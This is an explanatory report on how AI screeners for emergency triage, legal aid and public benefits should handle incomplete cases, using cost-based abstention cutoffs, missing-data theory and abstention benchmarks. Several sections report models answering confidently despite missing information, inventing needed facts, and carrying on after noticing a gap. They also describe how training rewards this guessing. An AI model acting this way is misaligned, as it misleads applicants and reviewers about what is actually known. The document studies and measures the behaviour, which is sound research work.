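# Should an AI Screener Abstain, Ask or Reject When Case Information Is Incomplete?

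## What a screener decides, and its options when a case is incomplete

A screener is a person or program that sorts requests for help before anyone examines the full cases, deciding whom to help, whom to keep waiting and whom to turn away. Nurses screen patients arriving at emergency departments, and intake workers screen callers to legal aid offices and applicants for public benefits. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do some of this work. The queue is usually long, so the screener has to work quickly, often from a few sentences or a half-empty form. A case is incomplete when the available information does not settle which decision is right.

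In emergency medicine this sorting is called triage. Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four questions for the triage nurse, in a fixed order. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention right now? If not, is the patient at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If not, how many kinds of resources (lab tests, imaging, a specialist) will the visit probably require? And do the vital signs justify a more urgent level? The scale sets the order in which patients are seen and turns no one away, so the risk to a patient from a bad rating is a longer wait.

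Legal aid offices give free legal help to people with low incomes, but they turn some applicants away. *Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) describes applicants who wait on hold for hours to reach an intake worker. The worker checks formal requirements, such as household income, and then whether the legal problem qualifies. The rules about which problems qualify differ between offices and can change from week to week. The offices have enough money to help only some of the people who meet all the requirements.

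Applications for public benefits often lack required proof. For SNAP, the US food aid program, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *State Agency Requirements for Required and Missing Verification for Regular Initial Applications* (2017) requires a state agency to request the particular item that is missing and give the household at least ten days to send it. If the household caused the delay, the agency may either deny the case on the 30th day after the application or keep it pending, so two agencies can lawfully make different decisions on the same incomplete file.

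### The possible responses and the two errors

A screener with an incomplete case has these responses available:

- To accept is to give the applicant help, or a place in the queue for it.
- To reject is to turn the applicant away.
- To abstain is to make no decision on the merits. This leaves open what happens to the case next.
- To hand over is to abstain and pass the case to a person who decides. Machine-learning papers call this "deferral".
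- To ask is to request a missing fact before deciding.

Default rejection is a form of rejection that treats missing information, or an unanswered request for it, as a reason to deny. An eligible applicant can be denied this way. The Illinois Department of Human Services' *Verification Requested But Not Provided*, a page of the state's policy manual, directs caseworkers to deny a food aid application by the 30th day if the proof has not arrived. The conditions for denial include a written request, ten days to answer it and an offer of help.

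A screener can make two kinds of error. A wrongful denial turns away someone who qualified for help, and a wrongful acceptance gives help, or a place in the queue, to someone who did not. In triage, the corresponding errors are undertriage, rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and overtriage, rating a patient as more urgent than they are.

Technical papers usually use the terms "false negative" and "false positive" instead, which can swap meanings depending on what the model predicts. For Steenhuis and Westermann, a false negative is a qualified tenant whom the screener rejects. In *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), which covers credit among other topics, a false negative is a wrongful acceptance, where the model rates a borrower as low risk and the borrower then defaults. Anyone comparing error rates across fields therefore has to check which error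 each label refers to.

The term "reject option" is a worse trap. In machine learning it means abstaining. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea back to work from 1970 and define such a model as an ordinary predictor with one extra output:

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} \varnothing & \text{if the model rejects the prediction} \\ h(x) & \text{if the model accepts the prediction} \end{cases}$$

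Here $x$ is the information about the case, $h(x)$ is the answer the model would give, and $\varnothing$ means that it gives none. The model is rejecting its own prediction, and the applicant's case is still undecided. So a system that "rejects" 15% of tenants' messages may not have turned away any tenants, though it may have if nobody follows up on those messages. Sargeant and colleagues list several more names for abstaining or closely related ideas, including "selective classification", "learning to defer" and "algorithmic resignation".

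The meaning of "abstain" also varies. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), counts an agent as abstaining whether it asks which patient the user means or only states that it cannot proceed. This is too coarse for screening, though it is reasonable if the only worry is an agent that acts on a guess. An applicant can answer a question, but one who is told only that the system cannot proceed has to work out what went wrong.

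Yang and Wu (2026) make this objection for medicine in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*. A model may withhold a diagnosis because one more fact could settle the matter, or because the case needs a clinician, and a bare "abstain" doesn't distinguish between these reasons. They therefore give the model separate actions for asking and for deferring. They also warn that a question prolongs the process even when it doesn't improve the decision, and that a needless deferral can delay care and add to clinicians' work.

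### What happens after a screener abstains

Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, compares abstaining systems with what philosophers call suspending judgment. When the question is "Is this person creditworthy?", an abstaining system gives a response other than yes or no. The comparison fits the screener's state of knowledge well but the applicant's situation less well, because a person can suspend judgment for years, while an applicant's rent falls due and illnesses get worse. After a screener abstains, the case goes to a person, waits, or lapses.

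Sargeant and colleagues call passing the case to a person "far from a neutral fix". In their credit example, applicants about whom the model is uncertain go to manual review, where they wait longer and their outcome depends on which loan officer they get. If the model has less data on some groups, their members go to manual review more often than equally creditworthy applicants from other groups. The lending model is hypothetical, so this is an argument about how such a system would work, without measurements from a real one.

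Waiting can harm applicants even when the eventual decision is correct. *Testimony by Martin O'Malley*, who then headed the US Social Security Administration, reported in November 2024 that close to 1.2 million people were waiting for a first decision on disability benefits, which took 227 days on average. The agency's chief actuary estimated that about 30,000 people died in 2023 while their applications were pending at some stage. This doesn't show that the wait killed them or that all of them qualified, but for those who did qualify, a correct decision came too late to help.

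A case lapses when time runs out and the agency closes it, or when everyone stops working on it. The effect is a denial, because the applicant gets nothing, though nobody has found that they fail to qualify. Lapses were common when US states rechecked everyone enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, after a three-year pause during the pandemic. Tolbert and Corallo (2024), in *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, count over 25 million people who lost coverage, 69% of them for paperwork or procedural reasons. Renewing coverage is not quite like applying for the first time, but cases lapse through the same mechanism.

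KFF's *Medicaid Enrollment and Unwinding Tracker* explains that Medicaid coverage can lapse because the state has an old address or because the person did not understand the forms, and that many of these people may still be eligible. But KFF Health News' *As Medicaid Purge Begins, ‘Staggering Numbers’ of Americans Lose Coverage* reports that New Hampshire officials found thousands of people who had not returned their forms and who earned too much to qualify. Because lapsed cases include both kinds of people, a lapse alone is poor evidence of whether a given person is still eligible.

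The law sometimes treats inaction as refusal. Under the Medicaid regulation in eCFR's *When a hearing is required*, people can demand a hearing if the state has denied their claim or has not acted on it "with reasonable promptness". In France, two months of silence from a public authority used to count as a rejection. A law of November 2013 made silence count as acceptance, but many procedures still follow the old rule, according to a document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

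Lawmakers and agencies therefore choose what a lapse means. So a policy of "abstain when unsure" is incomplete unless it also specifies who takes the case, by when, and what the applicant gets if nobody does.

### A tenant who has until Friday

In an invented case, a tenant writes to a legal aid office, saying their landlord wants them out by Friday. The tenant does not say whether they have received court papers, where they live or what they earn.

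Each of these gaps could decide the case. In the Missouri programs that Steenhuis and Westermann studied, a tenant in Kansas City could qualify on the mere risk of eviction, before any court case, a rule that the researchers themselves first overlooked. Income matters because the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid across the United States, sets a ceiling. The Legal Services Corporation's *Income Level for Individuals Eligible for Assistance* (2026) puts it at $19,950 a year for a person living alone in the contiguous states and $41,250 for a household of four. A tenant who earns $30,000 is thus over the ordinary limit alone and under it with a partner and two children. (Offices can make exceptions for incomes above the ceiling, which complicates things further.)

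A screener can infer little from what the tenant left out. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, collect evidence on how people without lawyers describe their own cases. In a survey of US federal courts, chief judges and clerks named missing material facts as a recurring problem. In an experiment with a mock online court, lay people reported the legally relevant details less effectively than lawyers who drafted claims from the same facts. People who do not know which facts matter will omit some that would have helped them, so a tenant who doesn't mention court papers may well have them.

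The screener puts the chance that this tenant qualifies at 40%. Suppose that this number is calibrated, meaning that out of every hundred tenants to whom the screener assigns 40%, about forty really do qualify. Suppose also that the possible outcomes have these costs, in arbitrary units:

| Response | Cost if the tenant qualifies | Cost if the tenant does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 4 (wrongful acceptance) |
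| Reject | 20 (wrongful denial) | 0 |
| Hand over to a person | 1 (review) | 1 (review) |

The figures in the table are invented, as is the tenant. One wrongful denial counts as much as five wrongful acceptances, and a review counts for much less than either error. The 1 for a review represents the reviewer's time and optimistically assumes that the reviewer then decides correctly and before Friday. Asking has no row because its figure would vary with the question, the delay and whether the tenant replies. Plain abstaining has no row because its figure would depend on what happens to the case afterwards.

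There are decent arguments for moving these numbers in either direction. Someone who loses a home over a wrongful denial might find 20 absurdly low. But legal aid is scarce, and time a lawyer spends on a tenant who does not qualify is taken from one who does, which suggests that 4 is too low as well. How much a wrongful acceptance wastes also depends on what acceptance leads to. It wastes one interview if the tenant only gets a full interview with an intake worker, as in the Missouri pilot, but much more if it commits a lawyer to the case.

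Governments face the same disagreement over public spending. Tolbert and Corallo point out that keeping people on Medicaid without rechecking them raises spending and covers some people who are not currently eligible. Many states are nonetheless extending such multi-year coverage to young children. In effect, those states tolerate more wrongful acceptances to reduce wrongful denials, and a state with a tighter budget or different politics could reasonably choose differently.

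The best response to the tenant's message depends on the 40% and the three costs. It also depends on things that aren't in the table, such as whether the tenant will see a question in time to answer it and whether anyone at the office is free to read the case before Friday.

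## How a case can be incomplete, and whether models notice

The tenant with the Friday deadline left out three facts but could probably supply them all if the office asked. Many gaps are harder to close. The table lists six kinds of gap, the response that usually fits each, and examples that extend the tenant's invented case.

| What is wrong | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing but obtainable | The tenant has not stated their income | Ask |
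| A fact is missing and nobody can get it in time | The court needs ten days to confirm whether the landlord has sued | Decide without it, or hand over |
| A statement is ambiguous | "Wants me out by Friday" could mean a court order or a shouted threat | Ask, spelling out the possible meanings |
| Two statements conflict | The form lists one person in the household, but the message mentions two children | Ask which is right, and hand over if the conflict remains |
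| A document is unreadable | The photo of a court notice is too blurred to show the date | Ask for a new photo, or have a person look at it |
| The designers did not plan for the case | The "tenant" pays by the week for a motel room, and the program only has rules for leases | Hand over |

A case can move from one row to another as time passes. On Monday the tenant can still send a pay slip, but by Friday afternoon the office has to act without it. It also matters whether anyone knows the answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) separates questions that lack a detail from questions nobody can answer. In its example of a missing detail, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at a prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Asking the owner for the weight resolves that question, but asking doesn't help when nobody knows the answer.

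Conflicts and unplanned cases are easy to miss because every box on the form may be full. Maximin Lange of King's College London, who tests language models on medical cases, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a model would make a fluent recommendation about a patient whose context was absent from its training, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case. A rule that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would miss that patient.

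### Why the information is missing

In a 1976 paper, *Inference and Missing Data*, the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can safely ignore why data are missing. Statisticians have since used that work to define three categories of missing data. Let $x_{\text{obs}}$ be what the file contains, $x_{\text{mis}}$ the value it lacks, and $R = 1$ the event that the value is missing.

- Missing completely at random: $P(R=1 \mid x_{\text{obs}}, x_{\text{mis}}) = P(R=1)$. Everyone has the same chance of a blank, as when a faulty scanner loses the odd page.
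- Missing at random: $P(R=1 \mid x_{\text{obs}}, x_{\text{mis}}) = P(R=1 \mid x_{\text{obs}})$. The chance of a blank depends only on things the file records. For example, people who apply by phone might skip the income question more often than people who apply online, but for reasons that have nothing to do with their income.
- Missing not at random: the chance of a blank depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for everything in the file. Tenants with higher incomes might leave the income box empty because they suspect that the answer would disqualify them.

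The name "missing at random" is misleading, since those blanks do follow a pattern. A worse problem is that an office can't tell from its files alone whether blanks in the income box depend on income, because the incomes it would need to check are the missing ones. To find out, it has to contact some of the people who left the box empty.

Many programs skip this question and fill the blank with an average or a zero. Suppose ten applicants live alone, and the six who state an income earn $15,000 on average. A program that writes $15,000 into the other four files puts all four under the $19,950 ceiling. That figure is a fair estimate for the group if the scanner lost those pages, though it may be badly wrong for any one person. But if the four left the box empty because each earns $25,000, the program wrongly accepts all of them.

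Entering zero for a missing answer can also cause a wrongful rejection. Suppose a tenant earns $30,000 and is under the income limit only because the household includes a partner and two children. If the tenant skips the question about other household members and the program enters zero, the file describes a person living alone on $30,000, and the program rejects them. In both examples the program has guessed, but anyone who reads the file later sees an ordinary number. Rubin's remedy, multiple imputation, fills the gap many times with different plausible values. If 40 of 100 plausible incomes would qualify the tenant, the screener can use a 40% chance of eligibility instead of a false certainty, but only if its assumption about why the value is missing is right.

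The tenant's silence about court papers is also evidence. Suppose that 50 of every 100 tenants who write such messages have court papers, that 30 of those 50 mention them, and that tenants without papers say nothing about papers. Then 70 tenants are silent, and 20 of them have papers, so silence lowers the chance of papers from 50% to 29%. Silence would rule out papers only if every tenant with papers mentioned them.

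Some records are complete in this sense. If a court's register lists every eviction case in the county, a tenant whose name is absent has no case there. Computer scientists make the closed-world assumption when they treat whatever a record omits as false, and the open-world assumption when they treat it as unknown. The choice of assumption can determine whether a screener should ask or deny.

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether language models follow a stated rule for handling missing information. In one scenario, the record shows that a software service passed its tests but doesn't show whether anyone approved its release. The prompt states whether the record is complete. If it is, the model should deny the release, and if not, it should request the missing information. In cases where the model should have denied, Llama 4 Maverick never requested more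 information, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 22% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 46%.

For the tenant, a needless question is usually the milder error, because it causes a delay. But *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) found that three models, given no explicit rules, tended to treat missing evidence as a "no". Instructions to abstain reduced that error but increased the opposite one, so an office can't assume that telling a model to be cautious will fix the problem.

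### Whether models stop at the gap

AbstentionBench is the broadest test of whether models decline to answer when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, covering missing context, unclear intent, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion and questions without a known answer. They ran 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They made some of the maths and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

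They counted a response as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out what was unanswerable, so the scores don't show which of these a model did. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. It ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions without known answers to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. (Another language model graded the responses, and was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled.)

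Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, with the ordinary models they derive from. Surprisingly, abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it fell even in maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. The working often contained doubts about the question but ended in a definite answer. Allowing more working raised accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or worse. Two models are a small sample, and the researchers got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of o1.

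*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in more models and compared reasoning models with people. Of the 126 participants recruited, 83 passed an attention check and were included in the analysis. Each participant judged six maths or common-sense questions as "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then wrote either the answer or what was missing. People were better at recognising unanswerable questions than every reasoning model in the comparison, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models' reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and probably longer.

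The researchers also located the sentences in the models' reasoning that mentioned missing information. The first mention came within about the first quarter of the reasoning, but the models carried on and frequently answered anyway. The comparison somewhat favours people, who saw examples beforehand and chose between two labels, while the models wrote free answers. But the prompt warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if so.

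*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on flawed maths problems. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The prompt offered "I don't know" as an answer, but the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the problems. In some failures the model invented information it needed, such as a $9.99 handling charge. In others it kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached its length limit.

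Yet a simple classifier that read the models' internal activations could distinguish flawed problems from sound ones, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of their reasoning. This suggests that these small models often detected the gap well enough but failed to act on it.

### Why training produces guessing

The usual explanation comes from Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). According to *No One Size Fits All* (2026), they argue that prevailing training and evaluation methods reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) reports that their table lists nine of ten widely used AI tests as giving no credit for "I don't know".

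The arithmetic is that of any exam. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points and "I don't know" scores 0. A model whose guess is right with probability $p$ can expect

$$E = p - \lambda(1 - p),$$

which is above zero whenever $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With no penalty, $\lambda = 0$ and every guess with any chance of being right beats "I don't know".

The tenant has a 40% chance of qualifying, so the guess "does not qualify" is right 60% of the time. The expected scores are:

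| Grading | "Qualifies" | "Does not qualify" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for errors | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| An error loses 1 point | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| An error loses 3 points | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, "does not qualify" scores best. Training a model with this scoring on a hundred such tenants would push it towards turning all of them away, including the forty who qualify. Deducting one point for an error doesn't change the best answer, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%, and here it is 60%. Deducting three points raises that threshold to 75%, so "I don't know" scores best. This grading still treats the two errors as equally bad. The legal aid office counts a wrongful denial as five times worse than a wrongful acceptance, so its threshold for abstaining should depend on which error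 it risks.

Some tests do penalise errors. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes one that gives full points for a confident right answer, deducts as many for a confident wrong one, and gives zero for "I don't know". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the most right answers, so a hospital choosing by raw accuracy would have picked a different model from one choosing by this score.

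Kirichenko and colleagues found direct evidence that rewards matter when they tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Abstention dropped after the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. But rewards are probably not the only cause. On questions with missing context, abstention fell sharply much earlier, when the model was learning to imitate example responses. The researchers suspect that those examples seldom included such questions, which would have given the model little chance to learn the right response to them.

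If rewards produce guessing, different rewards should reduce it. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Their reward was

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}.$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the final response is right (which includes abstaining on an unanswerable question) and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the working, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If the gap first comes up in sentence 5, a model that stops at sentence 6 and abstains scores about 0.92. A model that writes 20 sentences scores 0.63 if it then abstains and 0.13 if it guesses.

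The paper's abstract reports an average gain in abstention of 14.7%, and its results section reports a rise in recall of 0.175. The reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. The first mention of the gap stayed in about the same place or moved earlier, although a model could in principle get more of this reward by delaying it.

A plain reward that simply counted a correct abstention as a right answer also raised abstention, as the reward explanation predicts. Both results come from small models trained and tested on questions from the same two collections, so they don't show that the behavior would carry over to tenants' messages.

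Liu and colleagues increased abstention without retraining the model. Their method monitors the model's activations while it works and steers it towards abstaining when the activations indicate a flawed problem. Abstention rose from 17% to 61% in the weakest model and from 54% to 78% in the strongest, and accuracy on sound problems fell by less than three points. An office that rents a model over the internet usually can't use this method because it needs access to the activations. Such an office can still change the instructions, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without causing many needless refusals.

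### Quizzes and real gaps

The best figures on guessing by the newest models come from factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 such questions on 42 topics, which the firm Artificial Analysis runs on new models as they come out. When the firm announced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

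Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version, defines a "hallucination rate" as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

One measure of a model's tendency to guess is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest rate, 4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort in September 2026, down from 92% for its predecessor. Leading models therefore differ greatly, and an office can't infer a model's tendency to guess from its general ability.

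A model can also get a low rate without being useful, since one that refuses every question scores 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore publishes a net score as well, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and is neutral about refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, having answered 79% of the questions correctly. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right, so it still often guesses instead of refusing.

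However, these figures are weak evidence about screening. A factual question is complete, so any gap is in what the model learned in training. In the tenant's case, the model may know every rule of the legal aid office but not the tenant's income. Naru News describes a mechanism Anthropic found in one of its models that produces "I don't know" by default, unless a signal for familiar names switches it off. That signal could help with a question about an obscure person, but it would not obviously help a model notice that a tenant hasn't mentioned court papers.

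Quizzes with the right answer removed have a different limitation. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents MedQAbstain, a test built from multiple-choice medical questions. The researchers deleted the correct option and added "I abstain", which the instructions framed as a safety-critical choice. Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question. This is strong evidence that the models tend to answer regardless, because a model that can't see the question has nothing to base an answer on. But in the ordinary version of the test, the patient's details are complete and only the list of options is faulty, so asking the patient for more information would not help.

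*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to an incomplete case. For its test, MedAbstain, a language model found and deleted the details that each medical question depended on. Human annotators judged that abstaining was right for 77.55% of the altered questions they labelled. When the models being tested abstained, the annotators agreed 71.43% of the time, but the models abstained in only 13.16% of the cases where the annotators thought they should.

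Adding an "abstain" option made the models much more uncertain than deleting the crucial details did. Whoever writes a screening program's instructions should therefore list asking for information and handing over the case among the permitted responses, rather than expect the model to come up with them when a fact is missing.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, ran both kinds of test on the same five models, using a quiz with the right answers removed and 861 open-ended health questions from patients and clinicians, some of which lacked necessary context. The models ranked differently on the two tests, so an office that chose its screening model by the quiz could easily choose badly. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the quiz, picking a wrong option on 81% of the unanswerable items from US licensing exams, but answered only 25% of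 the open questions inappropriately. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the quiz, picking a wrong option on 55% of those items, but was second worst on the open questions, with 34% answered inappropriately.

Of these tests, the open questions most resemble a screener's work, though other language models graded the replies, and a model that asked for more information got no reply. Where physicians had judged that a question needed more context and nothing in it sounded dangerous, the models answered too soon in 73% to 96% of cases. Where context was missing but the question sounded urgent, they did so in only 5% to 36%. In one example with no sign of an emergency, a patient described recurring hand tremors with little context, and Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes. Prompting the models to seek clarification or escalate reduced premature answers across all the open questions by only four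 to eight percentage points.

Results from five models and one collection of medical questions can't establish how a legal aid screener would behave. If the pattern holds there, a tenant who writes "by Friday" is more likely to get a careful response than one who writes that the landlord has suggested looking for another place, even if both have the same court papers.

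## Abstaining: when withholding a decision costs less than making one

A screener that can estimate the chance that an applicant qualifies can work out whether abstaining costs less than deciding. The method comes from work on machines that read printed digits on bank checks. C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, wanted such a machine to withhold its answer when a digit was too worn or badly printed to identify. In papers from 1957 and 1970, both included in the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977), Chow assigned a cost to every outcome, usually highest for a misreading and lowest for a correct reading. The machine then gives the response with the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost over many digits that look like the one it has just scanned.

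### The two cutoffs

Chow's 1970 paper puts the same cost on every error. A legal aid office needs a version with unequal costs, which Hu (2011) derives in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* Let $p$ be the chance that the tenant qualifies. With the illustrative costs from the tenant's case, the expected costs are

$$\text{deny: } 20p \qquad \text{accept: } 4(1-p) \qquad \text{hand over: } 1$$

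A denial costs less than a review when $20p < 1$, or $p$ is below 0.05. An acceptance costs less than a review when $4(1-p) < 1$, or $p$ is above 0.75. When $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.75, the office should abstain and hand the case to a person.

The tenant with the Friday deadline is at $p = 0.4$. Denying would cost 8, accepting 2.4 and a review 1, so a person should look at the case. If the office had no reviewers, it would compare only the costs of denying and accepting, which are equal at $p = 1/6$. The tenant is well above that cutoff, so the office should accept, even though the tenant probably doesn't qualify. A model trained on exam-style grading, where both errors count the same, would learn to deny in this case.

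*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the office only needs to know which side of each cutoff the probability is on, not its exact value. The office should hand the case over whether the tenant's true chance is 15% or 70%. Precision matters much more near 5%, where a small error in the estimate turns a review into a denial.

Abstaining stops being worthwhile if reviews cost too much. With a review cost of $r$, the cutoffs are $r/20$ and $1 - r/4$. They move towards each other as $r$ rises, and they meet at $p = 1/6$ when

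$$r = \frac{20 \times 4}{20 + 4} \approx 3.3.$$

Hu credits this limit to earlier work by Pietraszek. At $p = 1/6$, denying and accepting each cost 3.3, and at any other probability one of them costs less than that. So a review that costs more than 3.3 isn't worth doing for any tenant. For the tenant whose probability is 40%, the limit is 2.4, because accepting costs the office that much.

In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) calculate the break-even cost of a review across a whole caseload. They divide the reduction in error costs from abstaining by the number of cases handed to reviewers. If errors on a hundred tenants cost 150 without reviews and 60 with 30 reviews, the reviews save 90, so abstaining lowers the total cost only if each review costs less than 3.

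Often the office has a fixed number of reviews rather than a set cost for each one. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, show that a system which aims for the most correct decisions should then review the cases closest to 50%. That advice is wrong for an office where one kind of error costs more than the other. A review saves the smaller of two expected costs, $20p$ for rejecting and $4(1-p)$ for accepting, which is 2.4 for the tenant at 40% and 3 for the tenant at 15%. With one review left, the office should review the tenant at 15% and accept the tenant at 40%.

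### Coverage and the errors that remain

An office may find it hard to put a number on a wrongful denial, but easier to say how many cases its staff can review or how many mistakes it will tolerate. For this it needs two quantities, which Rabanser and Papernot (2025) define in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself. The error rate among decided cases is the number of wrong decisions divided by the number of decisions made, so it leaves out the cases on which the system abstained. (Rabanser and Papernot use accuracy, which is one minus this error rate.)

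A system that abstains on its least confident cases gives up coverage and usually gets a lower error rate in return. Plotting one against the other for every possible cutoff gives the risk-coverage curve. Chow's 1970 paper includes formulas for a simple example, in which measurements from two equally common groups form overlapping bell curves. If the peaks are two standard deviations apart, the formulas give these values:

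| Abstentions per 100 cases | Coverage | Errors per 100 cases | Error rate among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 15.9 | 15.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 11.5 | 12.7% |
| 33 | 67% | 4.5 | 6.8% |
| 52 | 48% | 1.8 | 3.7% |

The first ten abstentions prevent between four and five errors. Going from 33 abstentions to 52 prevents fewer than three more. Reviewers therefore catch an error in nearly half of the first ten cases, but later spend most of their time on cases that the system would have got right. Chow found that the best possible rule shows the same diminishing returns in general, and remarked that removing the last errors usually takes too many abstentions.

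How quickly errors fall as a system abstains more depends on how well its confidence separates correct decisions from wrong ones. Suppose a screener would judge 80 of 100 tenants correctly if it decided every case. If it is least confident on the 20 cases it would get wrong, it can abstain on those and make no errors at 80% coverage. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, abstaining on 20 cases leaves about 16 errors among the other 80, so the error rate stays at about 20%. Real systems fall between these extremes.

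Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap from the ideal curve to five sources: cases that are unpredictable from the available information, a model too simple for the task, poor ordering, too little data, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changed conditions. For a screener with incomplete cases, unpredictable cases probably account for a large part of the gap, because a better model can't find information that isn't in the file, such as a tenant's income.

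A common way to correct an overconfident model is to rescale its confidence, say by turning every 95% into 85% and every 90% into 75%. This can make the numbers more accurate, but it leaves the cases in the same order, so at a given coverage the system abstains on exactly the same ones. In tests on image recognition, a popular rescaling method made the stated confidence more accurate but left the distance from the ideal curve largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance most, because it changed the order. Rescaling is still useful for an office that works with fixed cutoffs such as 0.05 and 0.75, since it can move a case across one of them.

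### A separate limit for each error

An overall error rate can look good while the system turns away many of the people it should help. In this invented example, 1,000 tenants apply and 100 of them qualify:

| | Qualify | Do not qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 44 | 9 | 53 |
| Denied | 36 | 811 | 847 |
| Handed over | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The system decides 900 cases and gets 45 wrong, an error rate of 5%. But it denies 36 of the 100 tenants who qualify. The overall error rate is still low because most applicants don't qualify, and they are easy to deny correctly.

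Weighing the costs doesn't necessarily help. The 36 wrongful denials cost 720 in total, and reviewing all 847 denied tenants would cost 847. If the screener can't tell those tenants apart, each has a 4% chance of qualifying, which is below the 5% cutoff, so under Chow's rule the screener denies them all. An office that finds this unacceptable can raise the cost it assigns to a wrongful denial above 20, or decide directly what share of qualified tenants it is willing to wrongly deny.

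Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, study that second approach. The user sets a limit for each type of error. For example, the system may deny at most 5% of tenants who qualify and accept at most 10% of those who don't. A program then learns two overlapping regions from past cases, one containing at least 95% of qualifying tenants and the other at least 90% of non-qualifying tenants, and tries to keep the overlap as small as possible. The system accepts a new tenant who falls only in the first region, denies one who falls only in the second, and abstains if the tenant falls in both.

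Moving a single cutoff reduces one error and increases the other, so it may be impossible to meet both limits without abstention. Abstaining on some cases lets the office meet both, but it must then review those cases, and there will be many of them if the two groups have similar files.

Kalan and colleagues also work out how much past data this takes. A program that learns from a finite number of cases will abstain more than necessary, and in the worst case, halving the excess takes roughly four times as many cases. The learned rule can also slightly exceed a limit, by a margin that depends on how many examples the program has seen of the group that limit covers. If few past applicants qualified, the limit on wrongful denials is therefore the less dependable of the two, although the office probably cares about it more.

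A screener can also meet a limit on errors by abstaining on every case. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026), a paper on sorting computer security alerts, therefore requires a guaranteed rate of decisions alongside any bound on risk. A legal aid office that buys a screener with "under 1% wrongful denials" should ask what share of tenants' cases it decides.

### Where the assumptions fail

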